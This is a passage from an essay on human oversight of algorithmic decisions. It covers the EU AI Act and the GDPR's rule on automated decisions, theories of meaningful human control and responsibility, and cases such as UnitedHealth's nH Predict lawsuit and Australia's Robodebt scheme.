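The deployer's main duty is in the European Commission's *Article 26*. Paragraph 2 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". The article does not mention time, but a reviewer without enough time can hardly be said to have the necessary support. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. They must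 keep its automatic logs for at least six months and tell people when a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI built into regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 because, according to its preamble, technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation kept the wording of Articles 14 and 26 but changed some related provisions. Employers previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently, and now only have to take measures to support that understanding. For AI in regulated products, the Commission may limit some requirements, including oversight, where other safety law protects people equally well.

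The Act also exempts any system already on the market when the rules start to apply, until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If the city installs its tool in November 2027, it could have more than two and a half years before the oversight duties apply. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU has only gained time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which is roughly the opposite of objecting that its oversight rule is weak.

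### When a score already counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's main law on personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is an older rule that applies today. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

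The word "solely" makes evasion possible, because an organisation could ask an employee to click "confirm" and then deny that the process is automated. The EU Court of Justice dealt with a version of this problem in 2023 in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the score to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the agency about her data. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the lender made the decision.

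The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency would say that it had decided nothing, and the lender would be unable to explain the score. As Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment, Article 22 can apply even where the person making the final decision has real power to decide differently. The Court looked at how the whole loan process worked and gave less weight to who was formally in charge of the last step.

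The reasoning fits the careless benefits office. Its reviewers can reject any name on the list but confirm all 300, so in practice the tool decides who gets a letter. In the careful office, reviewers reject 120 of the 300, which is good evidence that the tool does not decide. But the override rate alone can't show whether the tool decides, because diligent reviewers with a nearly perfect tool would also confirm almost every name. A court would need to know how the reviewers reached their decisions, and Laux and Ruschemeier think it is almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human really made a decision.

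They also argue that an organisation could comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still break Article 22 of the GDPR. The AI Act regulates how providers design a system and how deployers organise its use. Since the SCHUFA judgment, whether Article 22 applies depends on how much the system's output determined the result. If a trained reviewer is fully aware of automation bias but follows the score anyway, the organisation might satisfy the AI Act but not Article 22.

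Article 22 may soon change, as the Commission has proposed amending it in a package to simplify digital law. Writing for the campaign group European Digital Rights, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that the proposal would loosen the test of necessity, so that a company could justify automation simply because it had built its service that way. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament can begin once Parliament has agreed its own position. Until the two sides reach a deal, the existing article and the SCHUFA judgment stand.

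The United Kingdom has already replaced its version of Article 22, through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rule, a decision is solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone who assesses this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act thus spells out roughly the question that the EU court had to read into the word "solely". But it is more permissive than the EU rule, because organisations may take most significant decisions automatically if they inform people, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

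### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many people agreed that humans should keep control but few agreed on what made that control meaningful. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions for it, adapted from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), including van den Hoven, restate the conditions and try to make them usable by engineers.

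The tracking condition requires the whole system, people and software together, to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues illustrate tracking with a thermometer. The mercury moves with the temperature and not with the humidity, so it tracks temperature. Someone who changes jobs only for a higher salary tracks money in the same sense.

One way to test for tracking is to change a reason and see whether the outcome changes. If we add a payslip showing that the extra income of a household on the benefits office's list was a bonus, and the office still sends the demand, it isn't tracking whether people owe the money. If the household was instead overpaid through the office's own mistake and has spent the money, an office that still sends the demand isn't tracking the reasons for which the law allows a waiver.

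The office with the revenue target and careful staff passes the first test and fails the second. It responds to reasons, but they are the reasons of a head who wants money by December. Whether it is under meaningful human control therefore depends on whose reasons are relevant, which the condition does not specify. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues raise this difficulty and suggest that designers define a "moral operational design domain". Makers of self-driving cars already specify the roads and weather in which a car can drive itself. The moral version would also specify what a system ought to be used for, after interviews and workshops with the people it affects. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that the boundaries will stay blurred because people disagree about morality, and that the right answer may be not to use AI at all. Their proposal goes well beyond Article 14 because it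 makes the choice of a system's purpose part of the specification.

The tracing condition requires that a system's behaviour and effects be traceable to at least one person, among those who design it or interact with it, who has a proper moral and technical understanding of the system. That person need not be the reviewer. An analyst at the supplier who knows about the bonus problem and what a wrong demand does to a poor family could satisfy the condition without having any say over a particular letter. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also want people who make morally weighty decisions about a system to know at the time that they are responsible, and they want records that link any outcome to the human decisions behind it.

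Neither condition requires a person to approve each case. An automatic system could be under meaningful human control if it responded to every relevant reason and its designers properly understood it, whereas an office might not be, even if someone there signs all 300 letters. The philosophical version supports the aim of the legal one but casts doubt on its usual method.

It also gives a rule for when blaming a reviewer is fair. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take it from work by Frank Flemisch and colleagues on how people share control with machines:

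responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should answer only for what they have the authority to control, and should have authority only over what they are able to control. Ability includes skill, information, tools and time. A driver whose car warns them only a moment before a crash is in charge but has too little time to act. A manager who merely signs off an AI system's hiring recommendations has a similar problem, but may have chosen not to engage. The rule is meant to keep people from becoming scapegoats for systems they could not influence.

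### One reviewer and 300 files

Suppose one reviewer handles the benefits office's monthly list of 300 files and has ninety minutes a day for it, on twenty working days. That gives her 30 hours, or six minutes a file. Comparing a file with the payslips takes eight minutes. For each of the 180 households that really were overpaid, she needs another twenty minutes to find out who caused the mistake and whether the family still has the money. The comparisons take 40 hours and the further enquiries take 60, so the work takes 100 hours, which is 70 more than she has.

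On paper, her position may look satisfactory. The screen has an override button, the manual has a page on automation bias, and she has attended a training course. Her position could still fall short on the "necessary support" required by Article 26(2), but only if a regulator decided that support includes enough time.

The answer is clearer under the rule about responsibility. A proper review takes twenty minutes on average, so in her 30 hours a month she can review about 90 of the 300 files, though she has authority over all of them. If the office blames her for every wrong letter, it holds her responsible for about 210 files that she could not have reviewed. She remains responsible for how she uses her 30 hours, and for telling her manager that most of the list goes unread. If only the manager can waive a debt, she also lacks the authority to spare the families with forgivable debts, and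 can be responsible only for finding the facts and passing them on.

The office could shorten the list to 90 names or pay for another 70 hours of work a month, which is about half of a full-time job. It could also send 210 letters without review and admit that it does so. That would satisfy the rule for the reviewer, because she would be responsible only for the letters she could review, but the households would be no better off. The rule helps identify when blaming her is unfair, but the office can follow it without improving any of the letters. Having enough time also doesn't guarantee that she will spot the errors, and whether she does is a question for experiments.

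### Awareness of the bias

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, in this case automation bias. They find the choice surprising because reviewers are also subject to other biases, such as algorithm aversion, a tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. The European Parliament, referring to experiments, had warned that people might come to trust AI more than their own judgement and lose the chance to practise their skills. The final Act kept the term without this explanation.

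Their main objection is that the Act requires awareness of automation bias, but the problem is the bias itself. A provider might conclude that a warning in the manual is enough. The reviewer with 300 files may know all about automation bias and still accept the last nine names of the afternoon without looking. A lighter caseload could make her less prone to the bias without making her more aware of it, so a duty that covers only awareness leaves out some of the measures most likely to help.

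Laux and Ruschemeier suggest a stricter reading. Since paragraph 1 requires oversight to be effective, they argue, a provider that never checks whether its warnings work has not complied. This seems a reasonable way to read the two paragraphs together, but no court can test it before the duties apply. The legislators' caution also has some merit, because psychologists do not yet know how to remove automation bias reliably, and nobody could comply with a law that required its absence. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards under the Act to refer to the current state of research, perhaps with a checklist of causes and remedies. They consider testing each oversight arrangement for the bias a possible gold standard, though probably too expensive to require everywhere. Technical standards suit this purpose because experts can revise them as the research changes, but the EU is still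 waiting for them.

The split between provider and deployer is a further problem, because the Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's article. The provider controls the design of the screen and what the manual explains, both of which affect the bias. But the bias also depends on workload, training, tiredness, the social setting and whether reviewers have to account for their decisions, and the deployer controls most of these. In the example, the supplier can display the payslip next to the score, but the city decides that a file gets six minutes. The mismatch arose because legislators modelled this part of the Act on product safety law, which mainly regulates manufacturers.

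One reply is that Articles 14 and 26 should be read together. If legislators thought automation bias important enough to name in Article 14, then the "competence, training" and "support" that a deployer must provide under Article 26 should include whatever protects reviewers against it. Laux and Ruschemeier call this interpretation plausible. The Commission could confirm it in the guidelines on both articles that the Act, as amended in 2026, directs it to write.

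Enforcement would still be difficult. A breach can lead to a large fine, but a single wrong decision rarely shows that a reviewer was biased, since careful people also make mistakes. Re-running the work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine working conditions and the time stamps on decisions. A log of 300 confirmations at twenty-second intervals would be hard to reconcile with careful review. But the minimum period for keeping logs is only six months, so a family that discovers the mistake after eight months may find that the log has been deleted.

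Proving that a reviewer wrongly followed a tool also requires knowing the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier use an example from hiring. A provider defines its system as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. From ten men and ten women, the system selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the output fails the provider's test. But the difference is a single candidate, and an overseer might sensibly judge the result fair. The provider's figure would not bind the overseer anyway, because EU discrimination law depends more on context than on such thresholds. In the benefits office, a payslip can show whether a payment was a bonus, but no document can settle how much hardship is enough to forgive a debt. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) also finds no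 clear standard yet for when oversight is effective or when a reviewer understands a system well enough. National guidance has begun to appear, including a guideline on human oversight from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA.

Because the Act names only automation bias, it may also push reviewers towards the opposite mistake. Suppose a reviewer who has plenty of time and has received many warnings about automation bias rejects all 120 false matches but also 36 of the 180 correct ones. The office may be able to bear the lost money, but needless overrides of a tool that detects tumours could lead to deaths. Laux and Ruschemeier think the Act may reflect a deliberate preference for human autonomy, under which wrongly rejecting the machine's advice is a lesser fault than wrongly following it. That preference is defensible for demands on poor households but doubtful as a general rule, because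 a patient whose tumour is missed gains nothing from the doctor's independence.

Article 14 may not apply to some decision support. Under Article 6(3), a provider can decide that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. No authority checks this before the system goes on sale. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias undermines the exemption, because a system meant only to support a decision may end up determining it. But the exemption is narrower than they suggest, because under the same article a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. That would cover many tools that score applicants or claimants.

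### The person the decision is about

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that research on human oversight focuses on whether the judge, doctor or caseworker still exercises sound judgement with an AI tool. It matters at least as much, in Ji's view, whether the person subject to that judgement has the opportunity to understand, question and reshape it. This criticism applies to Article 14, which gives the overseer an interface, an explanation of the output and a stop button, but gives nothing to the people affected by the decision.

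The household does have rights under other provisions. Article 26 of the AI Act requires the city to tell people that it uses a high-risk system to help decide about them, and another article lets them ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. Under the GDPR, they can contest some automated decisions. A defender of Article 14 could fairly answer that it doesn't have to provide every protection itself, and that a complaint is more useful when the reviewer can reverse the decision.

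Ji also makes an argument that these rights do not address. Procedures for challenging a decision usually start from a goal that someone else has set, such as getting the loan or the job, and show people how to reach it. Ji is mostly concerned with choices that shape a life, like a career, where people are still working out what they want, but the argument partly applies to a simpler matter like a demand for repayment. A family that proves a payment was a bonus can have the demand withdrawn, but it can't use the same procedure to object that the office should not be chasing forgivable debts to meet a revenue target. It would have to take that objection to the council, the press or perhaps a court, all of which require more time and confidence than most families in debt have.

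Closer contact with the households would also help the reviewer. The office could write to all 300 before it demands anything, set out what the payroll records show, and ask whether the figures are right. Many of the 120 families listed by mistake could then explain the bonus themselves, and some of the others would mention that the money is gone. The reviewer would learn facts that are in no database and have more of her 30 hours for the difficult files. Some families won't reply, often because they are ill, afraid of official letters or unable to read them. The office should not take their silence as agreement, and the reviewer should open their files first.

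## The view that organisations and designers should answer, not the last person in the chain

The reviewer's managers, the software supplier and the council chose the length of her 300-file list, the six minutes she has for each file, and the revenue target. Some philosophers, legal scholars and computer scientists conclude that the people who made those choices should answer for the wrong letters. In their view, making the reviewer answerable mainly protects people who have more power over the outcome than she does.

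The figures from the invented benefits office support this view. If the reviewer randomly picks the 90 files she has time to examine properly, she will catch about 36 of the 120 false matches. If the supplier's rule about bonuses causes 100 of the 120, correcting that rule once would spare more households every month than all her work does.

Who gets blamed also affects whether the city fixes the problem. Paying for the missing 70 hours would cost the city money every month, while reprimanding the reviewer costs almost nothing. If a reprimand satisfies the household and the newspapers, the people who control the budget have little reason to pay for those hours, and the next reviewer gets the same 300 files.

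A reviewer can even make a bad tool easier to adopt. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) of the University of Michigan argues that people mostly cannot supervise algorithms in the way these policies expect, a claim that experiments can test. He also argues that the policies reassure the public about faulty tools and let agencies and vendors avoid answering for the harm. One of his examples comes from Detroit, where police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after face recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter on video. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work. The detectives had been careless, but the department had chosen to use the software and decided how much checking a match needed.

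### Many hands and three other barriers

Diffuse responsibility is usually called the "problem of many hands", a name the political theorist Dennis Thompson gave it in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Thompson thought that blaming whoever is at the top, or the organisation as a whole, as people usually do, distorts responsibility. A minister may have had no way of knowing what a distant office did, and blaming everyone treats the clerk who posted the envelope as equally responsible as the manager who set the target. He preferred to ask what each person caused, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

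Helen Nissenbaum, whose proposal for strict liability came up earlier, argued in 1996 that computers make the problem worse. She described four barriers to accountability, which she and her co-authors restate in Cooper, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*:

- Many hands make it hard to see who caused what.
- Developers talk about "bugs" as though errors in software were unavoidable, which hides the possibility that somebody was careless.
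- People use the computer as a scapegoat. A clerk who tells a family that "the system" says they owe money has named something that cannot answer questions.
- Software companies own their products and profit from them, but deny liability in licence terms that users click through.

Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25* applies these barriers to a radiation therapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, killing several of them. Operators had learned to continue past the machine's frequent and cryptic error messages, and the manufacturer at first insisted that the machine could not have overdosed anyone. Investigating only the last person to touch the machine, an operator who pressed a key to continue, would have revealed little about why the next patient was also in danger.

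The excuse about bugs takes a new form with tools that learn from data. The benefits office's supplier can truthfully say that any statistical tool makes mistakes and that nobody could have predicted this one. But somebody decided that a list with four in ten names wrong was good enough to use, and that person can explain the decision even if nobody can explain the individual error.

### When blame lands on the nearest person

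Nissenbaum worried mostly that nobody would accept responsibility. In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different outcome, in which someone who had little control gets the blame. She called this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system and the people behind it.

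One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed, because the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The operators misjudged the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. Her idea doesn't require them to be blameless, only that the blame they attract is out of proportion to the control they had. Testing whether onlookers generally blame the nearest person too much would take experiments, because a handful of famous accidents can't settle it.

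A crumple zone can form without anyone intending it. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, describe something closer to a manoeuvre. Their model is money laundering, in which a criminal mixes illegal cash with the takings of a legitimate business. In agency laundering, people mix their own choices with the workings of some other process, so that others no longer think to ask them for reasons. A person launders their agency when five conditions hold:

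1. They are morally responsible for some area of activity.
2. They ensure that another process, person or entity helps to cause what happens in it.
3. They credit that process or person, openly or by implication, with a quality such as neutrality or reliability.
4. They thereby obscure how much they themselves caused.
5. As a result, they fail to account adequately for events that are their responsibility.

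Rubel and colleagues illustrate this with the head of a university department who wants to abolish a subject without angering the people who teach it. The head appoints a committee of colleagues who want the same thing, and tells anyone who complains that the committee decided. Another head might foresee the same result, but appoint a committee because departments ought to govern themselves. That would be honest delegation, because this head owes an explanation only for setting up the committee.

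The head of the revenue-driven benefits office would meet all five conditions by telling the council that an objective system selects the cases. A family that asks why it must repay a forgivable debt would hear about data matching but not about the revenue target. The head could achieve the same by announcing that a trained officer checks every case. Rubel and colleagues also argue that a human in the loop can be used to launder agency just as effectively as automation can.

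Rubel and colleagues use real cases to show why the explanation people receive matters. When deciding which teachers to dismiss, Houston's school district used EVAAS, a system that rates teachers from their pupils' test scores. The district defended it as a reliable measure of pupils' progress, but that progress is only a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for good teaching. The American Statistical Association had pointed out in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on test scores. Rubel and colleagues conclude that the district gave the dismissed teachers a faulty account of why they had lost their jobs.

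They contrast this with the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in the case of Eric Loomis, whose sentencing judge had referred to COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk of reoffending. The court allowed judges to consider the score but not to use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required them to support the sentence with independent factors. Rubel and colleagues think this avoids laundering because the judge still has to give reasons. They may be too generous, since, as they acknowledge, the judge could have been rationalising a conclusion that came from the score. The ruling cannot ensure that the reasons a judge gives are the ones that produced the sentence.

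### The analyst and the decision-maker

Laundering involves hiding a choice, but responsibility can also disappear when two honest people each assume the other has dealt with a problem. Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, trace this to the division of labour between an analyst, who builds a model, and a decision-maker, who uses it and is in theory responsible.

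The analyst and the decision-maker know different things. The analyst understands the method and its limits, but has to set general rules before any case arises. The decision-maker knows the exceptions, the earlier complaints and what happened the last time someone tried a shortcut. Bellenguez and colleagues argue that the two can never fully transfer this practical knowledge to the model in advance, because much of it is hard to put into words and some of it concerns cases that have not come up yet.

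Their main example is a delivery company. A manager who plans routes by hand tries to keep them short but cannot find the shortest, which leaves drivers some slack to rest or reorder stops. An algorithm can remove nearly all of that slack. The manager never asked for routes that exhaust drivers, and the analyst minimised distance because that is the standard way to treat a routing problem. They also retell a case from Ackoff in which analysts thought only of money and carefully optimised a bonus scheme. The workers rejected it but accepted one that paid them in free time. In both cases, analysts who appeared to be choosing only a method were also partly choosing the goal.

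Bellenguez and colleagues describe a "grey area" between the two roles, which grows when many offices share one tool. The analyst then works further from actual cases, and the decision-makers see their cases mainly through the tool's categories. Bellenguez and colleagues expect this to cause "ethical deskilling", a loss of judgment much like the one Moser and colleagues feared, and likewise unmeasured. The grey area is more plausible than the deskilling because it doesn't require anyone's abilities to change. In the benefits office, the supplier may expect reviewers to catch the bonuses, while the reviewers assume the supplier tested for them.

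A contract could remove some of this uncertainty by listing the tool's assumptions and naming someone to check each one. The supplier might answer for how the tool reads a payslip, and the head of the office for what share of false matches is acceptable. The list would miss cases that neither side foresaw, so someone would also need to collect these as they arise and have the authority to change the model.

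### Green's test before adoption

Green would settle much of this before an agency starts using the tool, by making the institution prove its case in two stages.

In the first stage, the agency must show in writing that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision. The benefits office could probably show this for comparing payroll records, but would struggle to show it for judging whether a family's hardship is severe enough to forgive a debt. If the agency plans to rely on human oversight, it must also provide evidence that the oversight works. The office might give its reviewers 300 old files with known answers, allow six minutes for each, and count how many of the 120 false matches they catch. If they caught only 40, the office could no longer tell the council that human review protects households. It would have to give reviewers more time, shorten the list or abandon the tool.

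In the second, political stage, the agency publishes its justification, the public can examine it, and a democratic body must approve the plan before the agency can adopt the tool. In the example, the head of the office would have to defend the revenue target to people who could reject it. This goes further than Article 14 of the AI Act, which does not provide for a vote on the purpose of the letters.

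The proposal moves the burden of proof from the reviewer, who would otherwise have to show after a disaster that the job was impossible, to the people who designed the job. Its weaknesses are mostly practical. Reviewers who know they are in a trial may check more carefully than they will in normal work, and the results become outdated when the software or staffing changes. Small agencies may have nobody who can run such a trial. Green's test could also delay a tool that makes fewer mistakes than the staff it would assist, even though those staff never had to pass a test themselves. A council that wants the money may also approve the target knowing the risks, though the procedure would at least establish who chose it.

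### The nursing home estimates

A long-running lawsuit in Minnesota concerns an arrangement in which a doctor formally makes the decision while the company sets targets based on a tool's estimate. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance that the US government pays to cover older and disabled people. After a hospital stay, a plan may pay for a patient to recover in a nursing home for as long as this is medically necessary. naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, developed nH Predict, a tool that estimates the length of a patient's nursing home stay by comparing the patient with records of earlier patients.

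Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT investigated the tool in 2023. In one case, it estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. Her insurer, a smaller company that used naviHealth's services, stopped paying on the seventeenth day, although she could not yet dress herself or push a walker. An administrative judge eventually ruled in her favour, but by then she had spent her savings on care.

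STAT also reported that a case manager follows the patient's progress and prepares the file, while a medical director, who is a doctor, makes any formal decision to stop paying. According to internal documents and former employees, UnitedHealth's managers told case managers in 2022 to keep stays within 3 per cent of the tool's estimate, and narrowed this to 1 per cent in 2023. Employees who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. For a 20-day stay, 1 per cent is less than five hours. Even if the target applied to an average over many patients, it would leave case managers little room to act on what they saw at the bedside.

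If this account is right, the case manager had information but little freedom, and the medical director had formal authority but depended on a file that someone else had prepared under pressure. The managers who set the target never had to decide about a particular patient, but they chose the goal when they turned a forecast of how long people usually stay into a standard for how long each patient should stay. No one below them could reopen that choice.

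UnitedHealth disputes this account and says the lawsuit has no merit. It has said that nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need and does not make coverage decisions, which medical directors make under Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. A company could use an estimate in this way, for instance to help a family prepare for a patient's return. The targets are more important evidence than the tool's accuracy because they help show whether staff could depart from the estimate when a patient needed longer.

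The plaintiffs, including the estates of patients who have died, allege that more than 90 per cent of the denials that patients appeal are overturned. That is not the tool's error rate, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal, so appeals would correct few errors, however many there are.

No court has yet decided who is right. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. The company had told members in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The surviving claims therefore concern whether it kept that promise, a narrower question than whether its target was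 defensible.

In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records, granting the plaintiffs' requests at least partly in six of seven categories, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. They include records on whether the company designed the tool to override doctors' clinical judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. In May, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the timetable for deciding whether the plaintiffs can sue on behalf of a whole class of patients, and gave them until September to submit expert evidence. UnitedHealth then asked to add a defence based on the rule that courts should not second-guess rates filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs opposed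 this in August, arguing in the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the deadline for new defences had passed more than a year earlier.

The plaintiffs have sued three companies, and no case manager or medical director by name, in line with the view that organisations should answer. It has taken nearly three years to obtain the records that would show how the organisation worked, and several of the patients died long before that.

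### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme differs from the nursing home case because almost no one reviewed the calculation before the letter went out. Australian benefits depend on a person's earnings in each fortnight. From 2015 the government took people's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly over 26 fortnights and treated the average as their actual earnings unless they could prove otherwise.

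In a simplified example of the error, a woman earns A$1,300 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, when she earns nothing. Her annual income is A$16,900, which averages A$650 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar of earnings above A$150 a fortnight, averaging makes it look as if the government overpaid her by A$250 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed. The government bills her for A$3,250, although she owes nothing.

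Staff had previously looked into such discrepancies themselves, for instance by asking employers for records. The scheme left that work to the recipients, who sometimes had to find payslips from years earlier. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The judge who approved a settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people. In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal". More careful staff would not have fixed it, because an official who applied the averaging method perfectly would have sent the woman the same bill.

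The Royal Commission's report describes several people who questioned the method. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging was inconsistent with the law. In early 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of the department running the scheme to explain how it produced false debts. The same year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that an average alone could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and other recipients did not learn of the rulings because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. In 2018 an outside law firm concluded in draft advice that the method was unlawful, and the department never asked for a final version.

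Those with the power to stop the scheme had reasons not to listen. The proposal put to Cabinet included projected savings of more than A$1 billion, most of which depended on averaging, and a statement that no change in the law was necessary. The Royal Commission found that Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal position had apparently changed. Morrison rejected the finding. The Commission also found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department running the scheme, knew the proposal was misleading but stayed silent, knowing that the minister wanted to pursue it. Campbell had told the Commission that the omission was an oversight.

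The compliance officer and the lawyers knew that something was wrong but lacked the power to stop it, while the people with that power either did not ask or did not speak up. Cabinet approval did little good because the proposal that ministers approved left out the legal problem. Green's second stage might have helped more, because the department would have had to publish its legal justification, and outside lawyers could have read it before the first bill went out.

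### Whether institutional responsibility lets individuals off

The main objection to this view is that an organisation cannot feel ashamed or go to prison, and that shareholders or taxpayers pay its fines. If "the department" is responsible for Robodebt, the people who ran it can express regret on its behalf and move on. Even Thompson, who described the problem of many hands, shares this worry, arguing in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) that holding only organisations responsible either blames all their members equally or excuses them all, whatever each of them did.

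Thompson gives the example of the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001, which declined to blame individuals and wrote of a "failure of imagination". He thinks this also weakened its recommendations, because nobody can redesign a job without knowing which official failed to pass on which information, and what else that official could have done. He does not object to fining organisations or making them pay compensation, but he thinks individuals should be held responsible too.

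His alternative is to pursue individuals further than people usually do, by describing outcomes precisely and rejecting weak excuses. No one person caused the whole of Robodebt, but it is possible to say who left the legal advice out of a particular document. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, examines three familiar excuses:

- "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If this excuses one official, it excuses each of the others in turn, and then no one is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary to produce the outcome in the absence of any other sufficient action.
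- "I didn't know." A senior official need not have foreseen the particular mistake. It is enough that mistakes of that kind were likely, as they are when staff have strong incentives to hurry.
- "I had no choice." Officials usually mean that they did not choose the range of options. They remain responsible for what they did within that range.

These tests also apply to the reviewer, who is not always powerless. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, distinguish the strategic decision-maker, who chooses the tool and its goals, from the practical decision-maker, who handles the cases. They prove that if practical decision-makers can override the tool freely, the strategic one has no control over the result. Even a few permitted overrides can matter. Suppose tool A would score 100 on the council's goals if everyone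 followed it, but reviewers' overrides would lower that to 80. Tool B would fall only from 95 to 90. A council that ignores the effect of overrides will choose A and get the worse result. A caseworker who uses overrides to deny training to people she dislikes has real power over them and should answer for how she uses it.

But even carefully apportioned blame for past failures often adds up to less than the harm. Thompson therefore adds what he calls prospective design responsibility. After a failure, investigators separate individual mistakes from defects in the organisation. The organisation then names people to watch for such defects and correct them, or recommend corrections. If the defect persists, it is clear whom to blame, even though many hands produced the next failure. He accepts that this creates more hands, but with more precisely defined duties.

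The same approach can cover the choice of a tool and its goal. Cooper and colleagues, drawing on the political scientist Mark Bovens, say any such arrangement must specify who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. In the benefits office, the head could be accountable for the revenue target and the decision to use the tool. The head would answer to the council and an organisation representing claimants, every year and whenever more than, say, one letter in twenty turned out to be wrong. The head would also have to reply in writing when a member of staff reported a problem like the one Colleen Taylor found. The reviewer would still answer for how she used her 30 hours.

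Such an officer needs both independence and knowledge, and Thompson admits that these can conflict, since people who know an organisation well often have friends in it. The officer also needs authority. If the minister has already bought the tool and the treasury has fixed the target, an officer who signs for the tool will take the blame for other people's choices, just as the last person in the chain does.

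Those responsible must also face consequences, and Robodebt gives mixed evidence on whether they do. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials, including two former department heads, had broken the public service's code of conduct. This shows that investigators could trace a failure of this size to named people near the top. But the findings came almost five years after the scheme collapsed, and the commission could not penalise those who had already left.

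## The view that people should set the goal and let the better procedure decide

If the head of the benefits office answers for the revenue target, and the reviewer has time to examine only 90 of her 300 files properly, why should the reviewer decide cases at all? Some psychologists have argued for decades that in many jobs people like her shouldn't. In the strongest version of their position, people choose the goal openly and once, then leave the cases to whichever procedure meets it most accurately, usually a formula. People would be responsible for doing the right thing, and the procedure would handle doing things right.

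This view lets people decide what is worth counting, the choice Weizenbaum most wanted them to keep. Its supporters disagree with him about individual cases, because they think a person who weighs everything afresh each time mostly adds mistakes.

### Formulas against experts

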